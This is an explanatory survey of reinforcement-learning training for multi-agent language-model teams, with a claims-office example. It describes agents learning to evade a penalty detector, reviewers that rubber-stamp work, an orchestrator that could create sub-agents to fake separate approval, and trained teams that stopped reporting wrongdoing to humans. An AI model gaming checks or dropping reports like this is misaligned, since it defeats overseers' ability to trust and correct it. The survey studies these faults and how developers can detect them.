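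Developers can detect gaming more easily by checking some runs for violations with a second method that never affects the reward. If the first method, which sets the penalty, finds fewer violations while the second finds as many as before, the agents have probably learned to avoid the first detector. For a rule such as "no payment before approval", a program that can recognise the violation in the log can also block the payment when the system is in use. A penalty is more useful when no simple program can recognise the violation, such as when the intake agent hints to a customer that the insurer will pay. A person or another model then has to detect violations, which makes detection slower or easier to fool.

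## What jointly trained roles learn, compared with training one agent

When a team improves under a shared reward, its agents may have learned to work together, or each may have become better at the task. In the second case, the insurer could train one model on old claims, use it as the intake agent, assessor and reviewer, and skip joint training. Zeng and colleagues tested this with 36 training runs.

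The experiments used three workflows. In the first, a generator writes an answer and an evaluator accepts it or sends it back with a critique, for up to three attempts in mathematics and two in programming. The second is the voting workflow, with three voters and an aggregator. In the third, an orchestrator proposes a plan, three workers write solutions, and a synthesizer writes the final answer. Each workflow ran on mathematics and programming tasks, with both shared and separate policies, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. Every role shared the reward for the final answer.

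### One model in every role

As the key control, Zeng and colleagues trained one model alone, with the same algorithm and data as the jointly trained team, then used it in every role of the workflow, changing only the prompt. If the jointly trained team does no better than this control, its roles gained nothing from training together.

The table shows the percentage of 1,412 mathematics problems that each team solved at 1.7B.

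| Workflow | Untrained | Trained jointly, separate policies | Trained jointly, shared policy | Model trained alone, in every role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and evaluator | 28.7 | 57.6 | 50.5 | 48.4 |
| Voters and aggregator | 31.2 | 50.9 | 46.5 | 50.2 |
| Orchestrator, workers and synthesizer | 32.1 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 58.5 |

The model trained alone solved 49.9 per cent with a single answer and no team. All the teams improved greatly with joint training, but only the generator and evaluator with separate policies clearly beat the control. That pair beat it in mathematics at the other two sizes and in programming at the two smaller sizes. Zeng and colleagues did each run only once and treat differences below about two points as ties.

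### Where the advantage disappears

In mathematics, each answer had a limit of 5,120 tokens. The generator could continue an unfinished answer on its next attempt, while a model answering once had to stop. When Zeng and colleagues raised the limit to 10,240 tokens, the 1.7B model trained alone solved 57.4 per cent of problems, almost the same as the pair's 57.6, using about 4,000 tokens per problem compared with the pair's 7,500. At 4B, with a limit of 15,360 tokens, the model trained alone solved 76.3 per cent and the pair 75.2. The pair kept a clear lead only at 0.6B, where it solved 39.5 per cent compared with 34.6 but used more than three times as many tokens.

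On programming at 4B, the pair did worse than the model trained alone, even without a longer limit. With separate policies, the pair solved 30.3 per cent of the problems. The model trained alone solved 33.3 per cent with one answer and 39.3 per cent when it played both roles. The workflow therefore helped, but joint training did not. Training length may explain part of the gap, because the pair's run ended after 160 steps, while the model trained alone was at its best at step 280. A pair with a shared policy solved 38.1 per cent, so separate policies aren't always better.

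To find out why the pair led in mathematics, Zeng and colleagues replaced the evaluator with a fixed rule of asking the generator to continue if an answer hits the length limit. They applied the rule to the model trained alone and to the pair's generator. The table divides the pair's lead over a single answer into three parts, in percentage points.

| Source of the lead | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
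| Continuing unfinished answers | +1.9 | +6.0 | +6.7 |
| Using the pair's generator | +1.1 | +4.5 | +1.6 |
| Using the trained evaluator instead of the rule | +5.2 | −2.8 | +0.3 |

At the two larger sizes, the trained evaluator was no better than a rule that doesn't use the answer. The pair's generator made a clear difference only at 1.7B.

### What each role learned

The evaluator mostly learned to recognise unfinished answers. The next table shows how many first attempts it sent back before and after training with separate policies.

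| First attempt | 1.7B before | 1.7B after | 4B before | 4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished and wrong | 0 of 49 | 683 of 756 | 52 of 52 | 837 of 837 |
| Finished but wrong | 22 of 987 | 2 of 99 | 464 of 692 | 1 of 11 |
| Finished and correct | 0 of 376 | 0 of 550 | 137 of 668 | 5 of 548 |

At 1.7B, the evaluator caught about 2 per cent of finished wrong answers both before and after training. The untrained 4B evaluator caught two thirds of finished wrong answers, but it also sent back a fifth of the correct ones. After training, it caught 1 of 11 wrong answers, and 11 cases are too few to tell whether it had lost the ability.

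Few of the finished attempts were wrong because the generator had changed too. It learned to finish its first attempt mainly when the answer was likely to be right, and otherwise to keep working until it hit the limit. At 1.7B, 58 per cent of its first attempts were unfinished, twice the share for the model trained alone, but 89 per cent of the finished ones were correct. This strategy works only if the generator can continue after an unfinished attempt. When Zeng and colleagues accepted every first attempt, its accuracy fell to 38.7 per cent.

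At 0.6B parameters, the evaluator did part of the generator's job. The pair corrected 408 wrong first attempts in one evaluation, and in 344 of those cases the evaluator stated the right answer before the generator did. This explains why the fixed rule couldn't replace the evaluator at that size.

The aggregator learned to follow the majority, which a few lines of code could do just as well. At 1.7B with separate policies, it sided with the majority in 89 per cent of two-to-one splits, up from 73 per cent before training. When two voters agreed on a wrong answer and the third was right, it chose the right answer in only 4 of 21 cases. If two assessors forget the £250 excess and a third remembers it, an aggregator like this would usually approve £4,200.

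In 39 per cent of its outputs at 1.7B, the trained synthesizer wrote only an answer, almost always the one most workers had given. In its longer outputs, it sometimes solved the problem from scratch. On 14 per cent of all problems, it was right when no worker was. By then the workers were right 29 per cent of the time, and the whole team solved 53 per cent of the problems.

In mathematics, the voters, the workers and the generator's first attempts all ended below the model trained alone. The average gap across the saved versions was 9 to 12 points. The shared reward contributed to this, since about a quarter of the voters' rewarded answers were wrong. When Zeng and colleagues rewarded each voter for its own answer, the voting team's best result at 1.7B rose from 50.9 to 56.0 per cent. But these voters also later fell behind the model trained alone, so the shared reward wasn't the only cause.

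A later role can also hide an earlier one's faults. In one programming run, the workers stopped closing their code blocks, which made their own answers invalid. The synthesizer closed the block in the final answer, so the team still earned its reward and training never corrected the workers.

### When a reviewer doesn't review

Developers choose a role's name before training, but the reward determines what the role learns. If the insurer trained its reviewer like the 1.7B evaluator, the reviewer might send back a proposal that stops halfway through a calculation but approve a complete one that leaves out the excess. The log would show a review before every payment, even though the reviewer rarely checked the sums.

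A reviewer can object often without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. At 4B with a shared policy, the evaluator sent back 115 of 200 finished wrong answers and 474 of 836 finished correct ones, or about 57 per cent of each, so its verdict on a finished answer gave practically no information about whether the answer was right. The insurer can test for this by giving the reviewer complete proposals, some correct and some with known mistakes, and comparing how often it rejects each kind. The insurer can also replace the reviewer with a simple rule, as in the experiment above, and see whether the decisions get worse.

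A reward for the judgement itself can make a role's behaviour closer to its name. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, trained a searcher that collects documents and a generator that may decline to answer if the documents are insufficient. Their method, DAC, uses these rewards:

searcher's reward = s(1 − v)

generator's reward = a if s = 1, and v if s = 0

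Here s is 1 if the documents are sufficient, v is 1 if the generator declines, and a is 1 if its answer is correct. The generator therefore earns a reward for declining only when the documents are insufficient, and the searcher keeps its reward when the generator answers wrongly from sufficient documents.

These rewards can also make the generator too cautious. Suppose it estimates that the documents are sufficient with probability p, and that if they are, it would answer correctly with probability q. The average reward is pq for answering and 1 − p for declining, so answering is better only if p is above 1/(1 + q). If q is 0.5, the generator should decline unless p is at least two-thirds. A weak generator might decline so often that it never learns to use difficult documents. DAC counters this by adding irrelevant documents to sufficient ones during training, which gives the generator more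 hard cases in which declining gets no reward.

When tested with abstention switched off, DAC answered 42.3 per cent of questions correctly on a 7B model, compared with 39.6 per cent for a single agent trained to search. On an 8B model, the scores were 47.2 and 45.6 per cent. The generator was much less accurate on questions it would have declined, so its judgement about when to decline was informative. But the program mostly counted documents as sufficient if one of them contained the text of the correct answer, so the generator may have learned to look for a plausible answer rather than adequate evidence.

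### Two faults in the training

The comparisons between teams also depend on two faults in how training updates the weights. The first affects shared policies. Training averages the loss over the tokens of each output, so each token counts for more in a short output than in a long one. In the voting workflow at 1.7B, the aggregator wrote 163 tokens on average and each voter wrote 2,241, so an aggregator token counted about 14 times as much as a voter token. The aggregator wrote a quarter of the outputs but produced 76 to 90 per cent of the gradient, which determines how each weight changes. The voters improved slowly as a result. In programming, the two roles wrote outputs of similar length and the imbalance disappeared.

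Zeng and colleagues corrected the imbalance by multiplying each output's loss by the average length for its role. With this correction, the shared policy reached its best result at step 190 instead of step 400, but its accuracy then fell by 14.5 points.

The second fault causes a similar fall with separate policies. The three voters share one adapter, and training updates an adapter once for every 512 outputs it receives. Each training step produces 512 outputs from the aggregator and 1,536 from the voters, so the voters' adapter is updated three times as often as the aggregator's. At 1.7B, the voting team peaked at 50.9 per cent at step 190 and fell to 40.7 by step 300. The voters' outputs became more random, and nearly half of them hit the length limit.

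Merging the three updates into one prevented the fall for the rest of that run, which reached 60.9 per cent at step 470. At step 300, the corrected team already solved 54.2 per cent, compared with 50.2 per cent for the model trained alone in the same roles. The finding that joint training doesn't help voting teams therefore depends partly on an optimiser setting. But at that stage, a simpler method still did better, solving 57.8 per cent by taking three answers from the model trained alone and having a program count the votes.

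### What learning theory predicts

To compare how many training examples one agent and several agents need, Su and Wu assume that:

- rewards lie between 0 and 1, and outputs have a maximum length;
- the weights stay within fixed bounds, and a small change in them causes only a small change in the output probabilities;
- training examples are independent and come from a distribution that doesn't change;
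- a response consists of K consecutive parts, one per agent, and the total reward is the average of the rewards for the parts.

Let d be the number of adjustable weights in the single agent, dᵢ the number in agent i, and ε the acceptable shortfall from the best achievable reward. Without the logarithmic terms, the upper limits on the number of examples grow like this:

one agent: d / ε²

several agents, independent parts: max(dᵢ) / ε²

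several agents, dependent parts: K² (d₁ + … + d_K) / ε²

If three agents each have a third as many weights as the single agent and their parts are independent, the limit is a third of the single agent's. If each part depends on the earlier ones, the limit is nine times the single agent's, because early mistakes can spread to later agents. In the dependent case, Su and Wu conclude that the team keeps its advantage only if K² times its total number of weights is no more than about d. Three agents could then have only about a ninth as many weights in total as the single agent.

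Developers might treat dependent parts as independent and score each one separately. If the separate scores can differ from the true reward by up to α, the guarantee holds only when ε is greater than 2α. When ε is 0.2 and α is 0.05, the team keeps its advantage only if its largest agent has no more than about a quarter of the single agent's weights, and when α rises to 0.1, there is no guarantee.

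Su and Wu tested the predictions with small networks on artificial data and with Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics. Several agents learned faster than one when the task combined unrelated questions, but more slowly when it split a solution into thinking and solving.

Zeng and colleagues' generator and evaluator depend on each other, and each has an adapter as large as the single agent's, so K² times the total is 8d. This theory would therefore predict an advantage for one agent, but the pair did better in mathematics. The results don't strictly conflict, because the formulas give upper limits, which can't prove that the team needs more examples. The formulas also describe how quickly each system approaches its own best performance, and the pair's best may be higher because the pair can continue unfinished answers. The theory also assumes an unchanging distribution, which doesn't fit joint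 training well because the evaluator sees different answers as the generator learns.

### Larger models and other tasks

Teams compare better with single agents in results from somewhat larger models, but most of these results lack the control with one model in every role. Feng and colleagues used Dr. MAS to train a solver and a verifier on mathematics. With 4B models, the pair averaged 61.1 per cent with separate policies, compared with 55.9 for one trained agent. With 8B models, it averaged 62.3 with a shared policy and 60.7 with separate ones, compared with 56.6 for one agent. The verifier can trigger another attempt, so some of this lead may again come from extra turns. On search tasks with 7B models, the best team led by only 1.7 points.

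Zhao and colleagues report larger gains with AT-GRPO. The table shows the percentage of tasks their 8B models solved. The trained team used separate policies.

| Task | One trained agent | Untrained team | Trained team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box-pushing puzzles (Sokoban) | 14.0 | 16.0 | 98.0 |
| Path planning | 47.0 | 71.0 | 96.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 25.7 | 28.0 | 33.1 |
| Mathematics (OlympiadBench) | 54.8 | 56.5 | 56.6 |

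The untrained team beat the trained single agent on all four tasks. On OlympiadBench, nearly all the team's advantage came from the workflow, which included an agent that could run code, while in the puzzles nearly all the advantage came from training.

The strongest evidence against generally preferring to train one agent comes from the same path-planning task with 1.7B models. When Zhao and colleagues trained the two agents separately and then combined them, the team solved 16 per cent of the tasks, compared with 96 per cent after joint training. In joint training, one agent learned to write search programs while the other checked the results and corrected the list of moves, an exchange that neither could have practised alone.

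The results probably differ from those on Zeng and colleagues' mathematics problems because the roles share a different kind of work. A model that can solve a mathematics problem alone already has most of the skills a voter or worker needs. In path planning, each agent had to learn to use the other's output, and AT-GRPO also scored the agents individually. The insurer's intake agent and assessor may be closer to the planning pair, since the assessor can't price damage that is missing from the intake form. A reviewer that sees the same file as the assessor is closer to the mathematics teams, so the insurer should first try using the assessor's model in that role.

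## Training models to set up and lead their own teams

A developer chose the roles in all the trained teams described so far. But an insurer handling claims for 300 storm-damaged homes in ten towns may not know how many agents it needs or how to divide the work between them. It could instead give the whole job to one model and let that model create its own team.

*SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for agent swarms, uses the term for systems in which an orchestrator creates sub-agents during the task, gives them roles and tools, runs several at once and combines their results. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* notes that creating a sub-agent is one of the actions Moonshot AI's Kimi models can take. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model more or less likely to do it, just as it can with a web search.

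### A trained leader with frozen helpers

Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with a method called Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026), PARL trains only the orchestrator, while the sub-agents run on fixed earlier versions of the model. The orchestrator receives the sub-agents' reports as it would receive search results, and the training loss excludes those reports.

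The Kimi Team gives two reasons for freezing the sub-agents. Credit assignment is easier because the reward is only used to teach the orchestrator when to create sub-agents and what to ask of them. Training is also more stable, because agents that all learn at once have to keep adapting to each other. The drawback is that the sub-agents can't learn to write reports that suit the orchestrator. Zhao and colleagues' path-planning agents depended on this kind of mutual adjustment.

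The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it tends to end up doing everything itself, which the Kimi Team calls serial collapse. But an orchestrator could earn that reward by creating dozens of sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so r_finish rewards subtasks that sub-agents complete. The last term, r_perf, scores the result of the whole task. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training.

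Suppose both weights start at 0.2. An orchestrator working alone solves 60 per cent of tasks and receives an average reward of 0.6. With a team it solves only 50 per cent at first, but if r_parallel is 1 and its sub-agents finish 90 per cent of their subtasks, its average reward is 0.5 + (0.2 × 1) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.88. The higher reward leads it to keep using a team during training. Once the weights reach zero, the team has to solve more than 60 per cent of tasks to get a higher reward than the orchestrator would alone.

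PARL also limits how long a task may take, which it measures in critical steps:

critical steps = Σₜ ( S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t )

At each stage t, the formula adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest sub-agent. Say the insurer needs repair prices from the ten towns. Nine towns take 10 steps each and the tenth takes 40, so one agent would need 130 steps. An orchestrator that spends one step creating ten sub-agents and one step combining their reports needs 1 + 40 + 1 = 42 critical steps. Adding more sub-agents for the easy towns leaves the count at 42, but splitting the slow town into four equal parts lowers it to 12.

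### Kimi's scale and speed

Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, reports swarms of up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps that finish up to 4.5 times faster than one agent. The speed figure comes from wide searches, which are easy to divide because they gather many separate facts. The swarm also scored higher on these searches, with an F1 of 79.0 per cent compared with 72.8 for one agent. F1 falls both when the system misses items and when it includes wrong ones.

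Part of the swarm's advantage comes from giving each sub-agent a fresh context. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online, the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* lists 60.6 per cent for one agent and 78.4 for the swarm. But one agent reached 74.9 per cent when the software cleared old material from its context, which reduced the swarm's lead to 3.5 points.

K2.6, released in April 2026, can run up to 300 sub-agents and make more than 4,000 tool calls in one task, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*. The claimed speed-up is still 4.5 times, and a swarm task uses several times as much of a customer's credit as an ordinary task. The orchestrator takes about 15 steps, so its record alone shows very little of what the swarm did.

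Moonshot AI also says that a swarm can avoid groupthink, for example by having a product manager, a sceptical investor and a head of customer success review the same plan. If one model plays all three roles, the reviewers may still share its blind spots, as copies of a single model did in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

### A company that trains all its members

The company General Reasoning trains the whole team at once, using a method that *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) calls reinforcement learning from collective rewards. A CEO agent receives the task and hires up to eight specialists. It writes their titles and job descriptions, chooses their tools and can fire them. All the agents run on the same weights, share files and a message board, and can read one another's full records.

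Training adds up the rewards of all agents in a run and, as in plain GRPO, gives every token the same advantage. The reward counts only what the team achieves before a deadline, which rises from two hours to just over five during training, and this makes parallel work worthwhile. The team also loses reward if it hires fewer specialists than its limit allows. Like Moonshot, General Reasoning pushes the model to use a team, so the kinds of specialist it hires are more informative than their number.

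The trained model, Avalon-M1-Mini, has 120 billion weights. Over 200 training steps, its average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. This shows that a model can learn from one shared reward without frozen sub-agents, but not that training this way works better than freezing them.

Zarov and colleagues compared the eight-specialist company with three alternatives that used the same trained model. The first was one agent working normally. The second had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the company. In the third, eight agents worked separately and the model then picked one of their answers. The table shows scores in per cent.

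| Task | One agent | Company | One agent, same tokens | Eight separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs (IMO-ProofBench) | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| Finding obscure facts (BrowseComp) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |
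| Software changes (SWE-Bench Pro) | 27.5 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |

On the benchmarks where the company beat one agent, giving that agent the same number of tokens recovered about four fifths of the gain. Eight separate attempts scored within a point of the company on average. The company's clearest advantage was speed. It took about a third as long as the agent with the same number of tokens, and a little over half as long as the separate attempts. These times are calculated, mostly from fixed processing speeds, to remove the effect of busy servers.

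The separate attempts may also have been weaker than they could have been, because about 90 per cent of the model's training tokens came from team runs. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) point out in *s³* that the comparison lacks a model trained alone on the same budget.

### Leads, reviewers and fewer reports to humans

Early in training, every specialist usually reported straight to the CEO. Later, the CEO began to hire leads. In software-building tasks, the share of lead engineers among hires rose from about 1 to 11 per cent. The leads did most of the building, although Zarov and colleagues had expected them to act as middle managers who summarise other agents' work. Coordination made up 6.5 per cent of the leads' tool calls, compared with 31 per cent for other specialists. Those specialists read the lead's record 15 times as often as they read one another's.

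This saves the CEO work, but it also sees less. It looked at the lead's record 25 times as often as at any other specialist's, and it checked those other specialists 89 per cent less than comparable ones in teams without a lead. In the claims office, the CEO would be less likely to learn of a specialist's mistake that the lead had overlooked.

Reviewing roles doubled from 13 to 26 per cent of hires, and the share of runs with at least one review rose from 40 to 67 per cent. But a message counted as a review if it assessed a colleague's work and gave a verdict, even if the verdict was wrong. This matters because one of the evaluators trained by Zeng and colleagues objected to right and wrong answers equally often.

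Zarov and colleagues also tested what the agents did when they came across wrongdoing. They ran three scenarios 30 times at each of ten points in training. The agents almost always refused to take part, but they often stopped telling humans:

- When a team could take control from a human committee, every run at step 50 included a report to an inspector. From step 100 on, at most 7 per cent of runs included a report to the inspector or an appeal to the committee.
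- When other agents proposed a cyberattack, the share of runs with a report to the humans in charge fell from 77 per cent at step 50 to zero at the end.
- When a company wanted engineers to sign a false safety report, the share who told the regulator fell from 68 to about 37 per cent, recovered to 68, and ended at 53.

The decline may have happened because nothing in training rewarded reports to anyone outside the team. The experiments don't isolate the cause, so the decline might also occur in a single agent trained on similar tasks. An insurer shouldn't assume that a team that refuses to break a rule will report someone else who tries to.

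Training on a shared reward didn't make the agents cooperate reliably either. In a game where each agent could contribute to a common pot, contributions peaked at 81 per cent of what the agents had, fell to 31 per cent, and ended at about half. When agents could punish those who gave too little, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent.

### Four agents and four numbers

A team can also organise itself without a leader. In November 2026, the machine-learning company Hugging Face published *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs*, a small experiment of this kind that adapts a task from Jha and colleagues' paper. Four agents share one Qwen3-0.6B model. Each receives a private whole number from 1 to 99 and can send messages to the others. The team succeeds if any agent submits all four numbers in ascending order.

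The reward in Jha and colleagues' version is

R = S · (1 − 0.25 · tokens used / tokens allowed)

where S is 1 if the team succeeds and 0 if it fails. A team that succeeds with half its allowance earns 0.875. A failed team earns nothing however little it wrote, so giving up early doesn't pay. All four agents share one GRPO advantage, computed over groups of eight teams.

In Hugging Face's run, the success rate rose from 6.6 to 82.3 per cent over 75 updates. Oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that the trained team solved 26 of 32 problems it hadn't seen in training. The average number of messages per team rose from 3.48 to 6.28, while token use fell from about 13,000 to 8,000. Three messages can be enough if three agents send their numbers to the fourth, but extra messages give more agents a chance to complete the list.

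Giving the untrained team more attempts didn't have the same effect. With eight tries per problem, it solved 37.5 per cent of the problems and used about 103,000 tokens. Luck would produce roughly the same solve rate, because eight independent tries at 6.6 per cent each have a 42 per cent chance of at least one success.

The main result, 26 successes on 32 problems, comes from a single random seed and is compatible with a true success rate of about 65 to 91 per cent. A second run, using different training software, reached 60.9 per cent on unseen problems after 50 updates. The experiment also didn't compare the team with a single agent given the same budget. A single agent that received all four numbers would only have to sort them, so the result shows that agents can learn to exchange information, but not that a team does better than a single agent. Hugging Face plans to compare the two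 in later posts, according to 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), a Chinese news report.

The original paper has more of the necessary controls. After 200 updates, Jha and colleagues' teams succeeded 93 per cent of the time. Teams trained to imitate their own successful runs reached 35 per cent. When each agent was rewarded only for submitting a correct list itself, the success rate was 13 per cent, and many agents stopped sending their numbers because sharing helped only the others. An intake agent rewarded only for its own speed would have a similar incentive to leave an earlier leak out of the form.

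Jha and colleagues compared communicating agents with agents that work alone, using a maze that any one agent could solve. Six communicating agents beat six separate, individually trained agents by about seven points because they could tell one another which branches they had already searched. With four agents, the lead was too small to be conclusive. These results come from small models and one training run per method.

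The teams had trained with four members, and exchanging numbers became much harder in larger groups. If each message arrives and the recipient records it correctly 95 per cent of the time, an agent collects all the other numbers in 86 per cent of attempts with four agents, but in only 46 per cent with sixteen. With eight agents, Jha and colleagues' teams still did far better than the controls, but every method performed poorly with sixteen.

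Developers can also reward the messages themselves. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), one model plays every team member, and training scores several possible messages at the same point in a discussion. It credits the useful parts of each message, so a repeated point can earn less than a new fact in the same message. The model learns more from each discussion this way, but someone must first define what counts as useful.

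### Rules for roles that don't exist yet

A rule such as "the assessor may not approve its own payment" is hard to apply to a team whose orchestrator has just created a "storm claims closer". Familiar titles don't solve the problem either. In Avalon's company, for example, the CEO writes the titles, so a payment tool that accepts approval from any "reviewer" would accept it from any agent the CEO had given that title.

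The insurer can instead base the rule on actions, so that whoever proposes a payment may not approve it. But the orchestrator, like a single assessor, could get around this by creating one sub-agent to propose the £4,200 and another to approve it. The log would show two agents, although a single agent had made the decision. A stricter check could reject approval from any agent with the same creator as the proposer. If the orchestrator created the whole team, this would rule out every sub-agent, and the approval would have to come from outside the team.

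The insurer can also restrict how the orchestrator creates agents. Avalon's harness already blocks the CEO from hiring more than a set number of specialists. A similar check could prevent any agent the orchestrator creates from getting the payment approval tool, whatever the agent's title.

A rule trained into the weights can't depend on a fixed list of role names, so the training examples would have to vary the names while keeping the relationship between proposer and approver the same. If all agents share one policy, each new agent would start with whatever the model had learned about that relationship. PARL trains only the orchestrator and keeps the sub-agents frozen. The orchestrator might learn not to arrange a false approval, but the sub-agents would be no more likely to refuse one than before.

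## Training agents to keep to an assigned role

A shared reward doesn't teach agents to keep to their roles, so developers can train for this directly. They can fine-tune each agent on examples of staying in role, or penalise it when its behaviour starts to resemble another agent's.

### What counts as staying in role

An agent adheres to its role when it carries out its duties and stays within its limits. *Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as overstepping its role if its trajectory contains work that another role's written instructions describe. Commenting on another agent's work or suggesting a change doesn't count as overstepping.

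One of their examples is a code reviewer in ChatDev, which had to give its most important comment and suggest revisions. The reviewer pointed out that a program lacked its main function, suggested how to add it, and then wrote the new code itself. Only writing the code went beyond its role. Suppose the insurer's reviewer sees that a £4,200 proposal doesn't deduct the £250 excess. It would stay in role by returning the proposal with a note about the excess. If it changed the sum to £3,950 and approved it, it would be overstepping even though the sum is correct, because no other agent would have checked the new figure.

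The definition depends on how the developer wrote the roles. It gives no clear answer if the instructions let both the assessor and the reviewer correct arithmetic. A reviewer that phones the builder to haggle over the price exceeds its role, but it isn't overstepping in this sense, because haggling is nobody's job in this office.

An agent can also fail in its role by doing too little. *ATC* (Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, 2026) treats a role as a contract that lists required and prohibited behaviour. A reviewer that approves every claim unread breaks such a contract without doing anyone else's work. Suppose instead that the assessor submits the same wrong sum three times and the reviewer only rejects it each time, leaving the customer unpaid. The reviewer hasn't overstepped, but it has failed in its role if its duties include reporting the deadlock to a human.

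*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "goal drift" to describe an agent putting its role's objective above the team's goal. In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) measured a related drawback of assigned roles by giving competition mathematics problems to teams with a planner, an executor and a reviewer. Only answers the reviewer approved went to an outside evaluator, which knew the solution and returned a hint if the answer was wrong. With the model gemma-4, these teams corrected 22.2 per cent of their wrong first answers, while teams whose three agents all had the same general prompt corrected 60.9 per cent.

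The reviewers often withheld approval, and 84 of 316 failed teams never submitted an answer. In a smaller test, the researchers kept the role prompts but submitted an answer in every round, which raised the share of corrected answers from 19.8 to 61.3 per cent. The obstacle was probably the reviewer's control over submissions rather than the division of work. An insurer may prefer a reluctant reviewer, because it has no evaluator that knows the right answer and its equivalent of a submission is a payment.

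Keeping to a role is also different from playing a fictional character. *RoleCDE* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models dilemmas in which a character's values, such as profit, conflicted with ethical or legal ones. Twelve chose the character's values in fewer than half the cases. The paper then fine-tuned two small models to follow the character's values more often. An agent trained this way to play a miserly claims assessor might underpay customers convincingly but still approve its own payments, which is outside an assessor's role.

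A good result also does not prove that every agent kept to its role. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *TeamBench* that a team's pass rate can hide one role doing another's work. Users seldom report such violations either. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), they made up only 0.8 per cent of user-reported failures. In one case, the user wanted recommendations, but the agent changed the document instead. The low figure may mean that such violations are rare, or that users overlook them when they like the result.

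### Comparing behaviour with every role description

In *Improving Role Consistency in Multi-Agent Collaboration via Quantitative Role Clarity*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two ChatDev agents, the chief executive and the chief product officer, which discuss the requirements for a program before other agents write it.

They first ran ChatDev on software tasks with Qwen2.5-7B and kept only the conversations in which both agents followed their role instructions. They selected these by looking for a marker that an agent must write when it announces a decision.

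Next, they measured how closely each agent's behaviour matched every role description. A language model turns each description, and all the messages of each agent, into a list of numbers. The cosine similarity sᵢⱼ between two lists measures how closely the behaviour of agent i matches the description of role j. A softmax then converts the similarities for each agent into shares that add up to 1:

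pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ/τ)

A smaller temperature τ makes differences between the similarities count for more. If every agent matched only its own role, each pᵢᵢ would be 1 and all other shares would be 0. The role clarity matrix M measures the distance from this ideal:

M = P − I

clarity score = 1 / (1 + ‖M‖)

P contains the shares, and I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The norm ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries in M.

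For example, suppose the assessor's messages have a similarity of 0.8 to its own description and 0.5 to the reviewer's. The reviewer's messages have a similarity of 0.6 to the assessor's description and 0.7 to its own. At a temperature of 0.1, the shares are:

| | Assessor's role | Reviewer's role |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor's behaviour | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Reviewer's behaviour | 0.27 | 0.73 |

Subtracting I gives −0.05 and 0.05 in the top row and 0.27 and −0.27 in the bottom row. The norm is about 0.39, and the clarity score is 1/1.39, or 0.72. The score falls short of 1 mostly because the reviewer's messages resemble the assessor's job too closely.

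Finally, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the agents with LoRA on the selected conversations and added a penalty for a poor match:

L = L_examples − λ · (1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢᵢ

L_examples is the usual loss for imitating examples, n is the number of agents, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In the claims office, the penalty before weighting would be (0.05 + 0.31)/2, or 0.18.

### The examples did most of the work

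Zhou and colleagues tested the agents on 500 software tasks. They counted a task as a case of overstepping if an agent crossed its role boundary at least once in ten turns.

| Model | Training | Tasks with overstepping | Clarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 46.4% | 0.53 |
| | Examples only | 10.6% | 0.52 |
| | Examples and penalty | 8.4% | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 43.4% | 0.50 |
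| | Examples only | 0.0% | 0.53 |
| | Examples and penalty | 0.2% | 0.85 |

The full method worked well, but the examples alone worked nearly as well. With Qwen, agents overstepped in 11 fewer tasks when the penalty was added, which could be chance. With Llama, the penalty runs had one more case of overstepping.

The clarity score, by contrast, rose much more with the penalty, because the penalty optimises almost the same quantity. The score is a poor measure of behaviour. Two agents score exactly 0.50 when the comparison doesn't distinguish their roles, since every share is then 0.5 and the norm is 1. Llama scored close to 0.50 both before training, when it overstepped in 43.4 per cent of tasks, and after training on examples, when it never did. The penalty could also raise the score without changing what the agents write. The numbers for the role descriptions come from the frozen original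 model, but those for the agents' messages come from the model in training, which can learn to represent the same message differently.

The overstepping count also has a weakness, because it relies on the same decision marker used to select the training examples. For untrained Qwen, the overstepping rate was 46.4 or 67.0 per cent, depending on how strictly Zhou and colleagues read the marker's format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from agents learning to end a discussion in the required format.

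The training covered only two roles, product officer and chief executive, and the benefit of training each one differed between models. With Qwen, training only the product officer reduced overstepping to 18.0 per cent, while training only the chief executive left it at 40.6 per cent. With Llama, training only the chief executive reduced overstepping to below 1 per cent.

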